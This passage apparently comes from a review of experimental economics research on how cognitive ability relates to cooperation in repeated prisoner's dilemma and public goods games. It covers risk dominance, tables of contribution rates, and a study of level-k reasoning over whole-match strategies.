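Risk dominance is harder to achieve with four players. If each of the other three is equally likely to use grim trigger or Always Defect, all three will use grim trigger only one time in eight. Contributing in the first round costs a player 5 points for certain, and it gains 10 in each later round only if all the others contribute too. The expected gain therefore exceeds the cost if

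$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot 10\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > 5, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta > 0.8.$$

The table compares people who scored above the average on Raven's matrices with the rest. The middle columns show how often they contributed when they decided round by round. The last two columns show how often they chose a fully cooperative strategy when they had to specify a plan before a match. Such a strategy would keep cooperating if everyone in the group used it. The figures are adjusted for age, gender and field of study.

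| Chance of continuing | Abler people: contributions | Others: contributions | Abler people: cooperative strategies | Others: cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21% | 41% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 26% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |

More able people chose cooperative strategies less often than less able people when the chance of another round was 0.4, and more often when it was 0.9. The differences were not statistically significant at chances in between. For round-by-round contributions, only the difference at 0.9 was significant. The evidence at 0.9 is fragile, because the difference in strategies was significant only with the adjustments.

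More able and less able people played in the same groups here, so better partners can't explain the differences between them, as they could in the sorted experiments. More able people seem to have responded more to whether cooperation was worth the risk. They used cooperative strategies more when the game was most likely to continue than when it was least likely to, while less able people's use of these strategies did not change significantly.

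### Reasoning about a partner's whole strategy

A level-k model applied to each round separately can't explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because every player above level 0 defects. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) therefore applies the model to strategies for a whole match, with level-0 players choosing a strategy at random.

The data came from 394 students who played 25 matches, again with a 75% chance of continuing after each round. At the start of each match, they chose one of ten strategies, which a computer carried out. In the first and last matches, they also estimated how often other people would choose each strategy. These estimates matter because someone at level 1 and someone at level 2 can choose the same strategy for different reasons.

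Under the broader of the paper's two classifications, the share of students reasoning at level 1 fell from 42% in the first match to 29% in the last, while the share at level 2 rose from 28% to 37%. The rest fitted neither level. More able students were more likely to reason at level 2. Under the narrower classification, students one standard deviation higher in ability were about 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 rather than level 1.

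Whether level-2 players cooperated depended on the payoff from mutual cooperation. Some students played with the earlier payoffs, in which two cooperators earned 48 each. Others earned only 32 from mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. At 32, cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of continuing is above 0.72, but it is risk-dominant only above 0.82. The actual chance was 0.75, so cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant.

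| First match | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation pays 32: chose Always Defect | 27% | 84% |
| Mutual cooperation pays 32: opened with defection | 76% | almost all |
| Mutual cooperation pays 48: opened with defection | 2% | none |

Deeper reasoners thus defected more when cooperation was risky and cooperated when it was attractive. This resembles the result in Osaka, but the pattern results partly from how the researchers assigned levels of reasoning, which they based on people's strategies as well as their estimates.

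In Gill and Rosokha's data, cognitive ability did not predict cooperation. The computer carried out each strategy perfectly, so no student could make a mistake or lose track while playing. If abler people cooperate more mainly because they make fewer such errors, their advantage should disappear in this design, as it did. But Gill and Rosokha did not sort students by ability, so abler students did not benefit from playing only with one another, which could also explain why they cooperated no more than other students.
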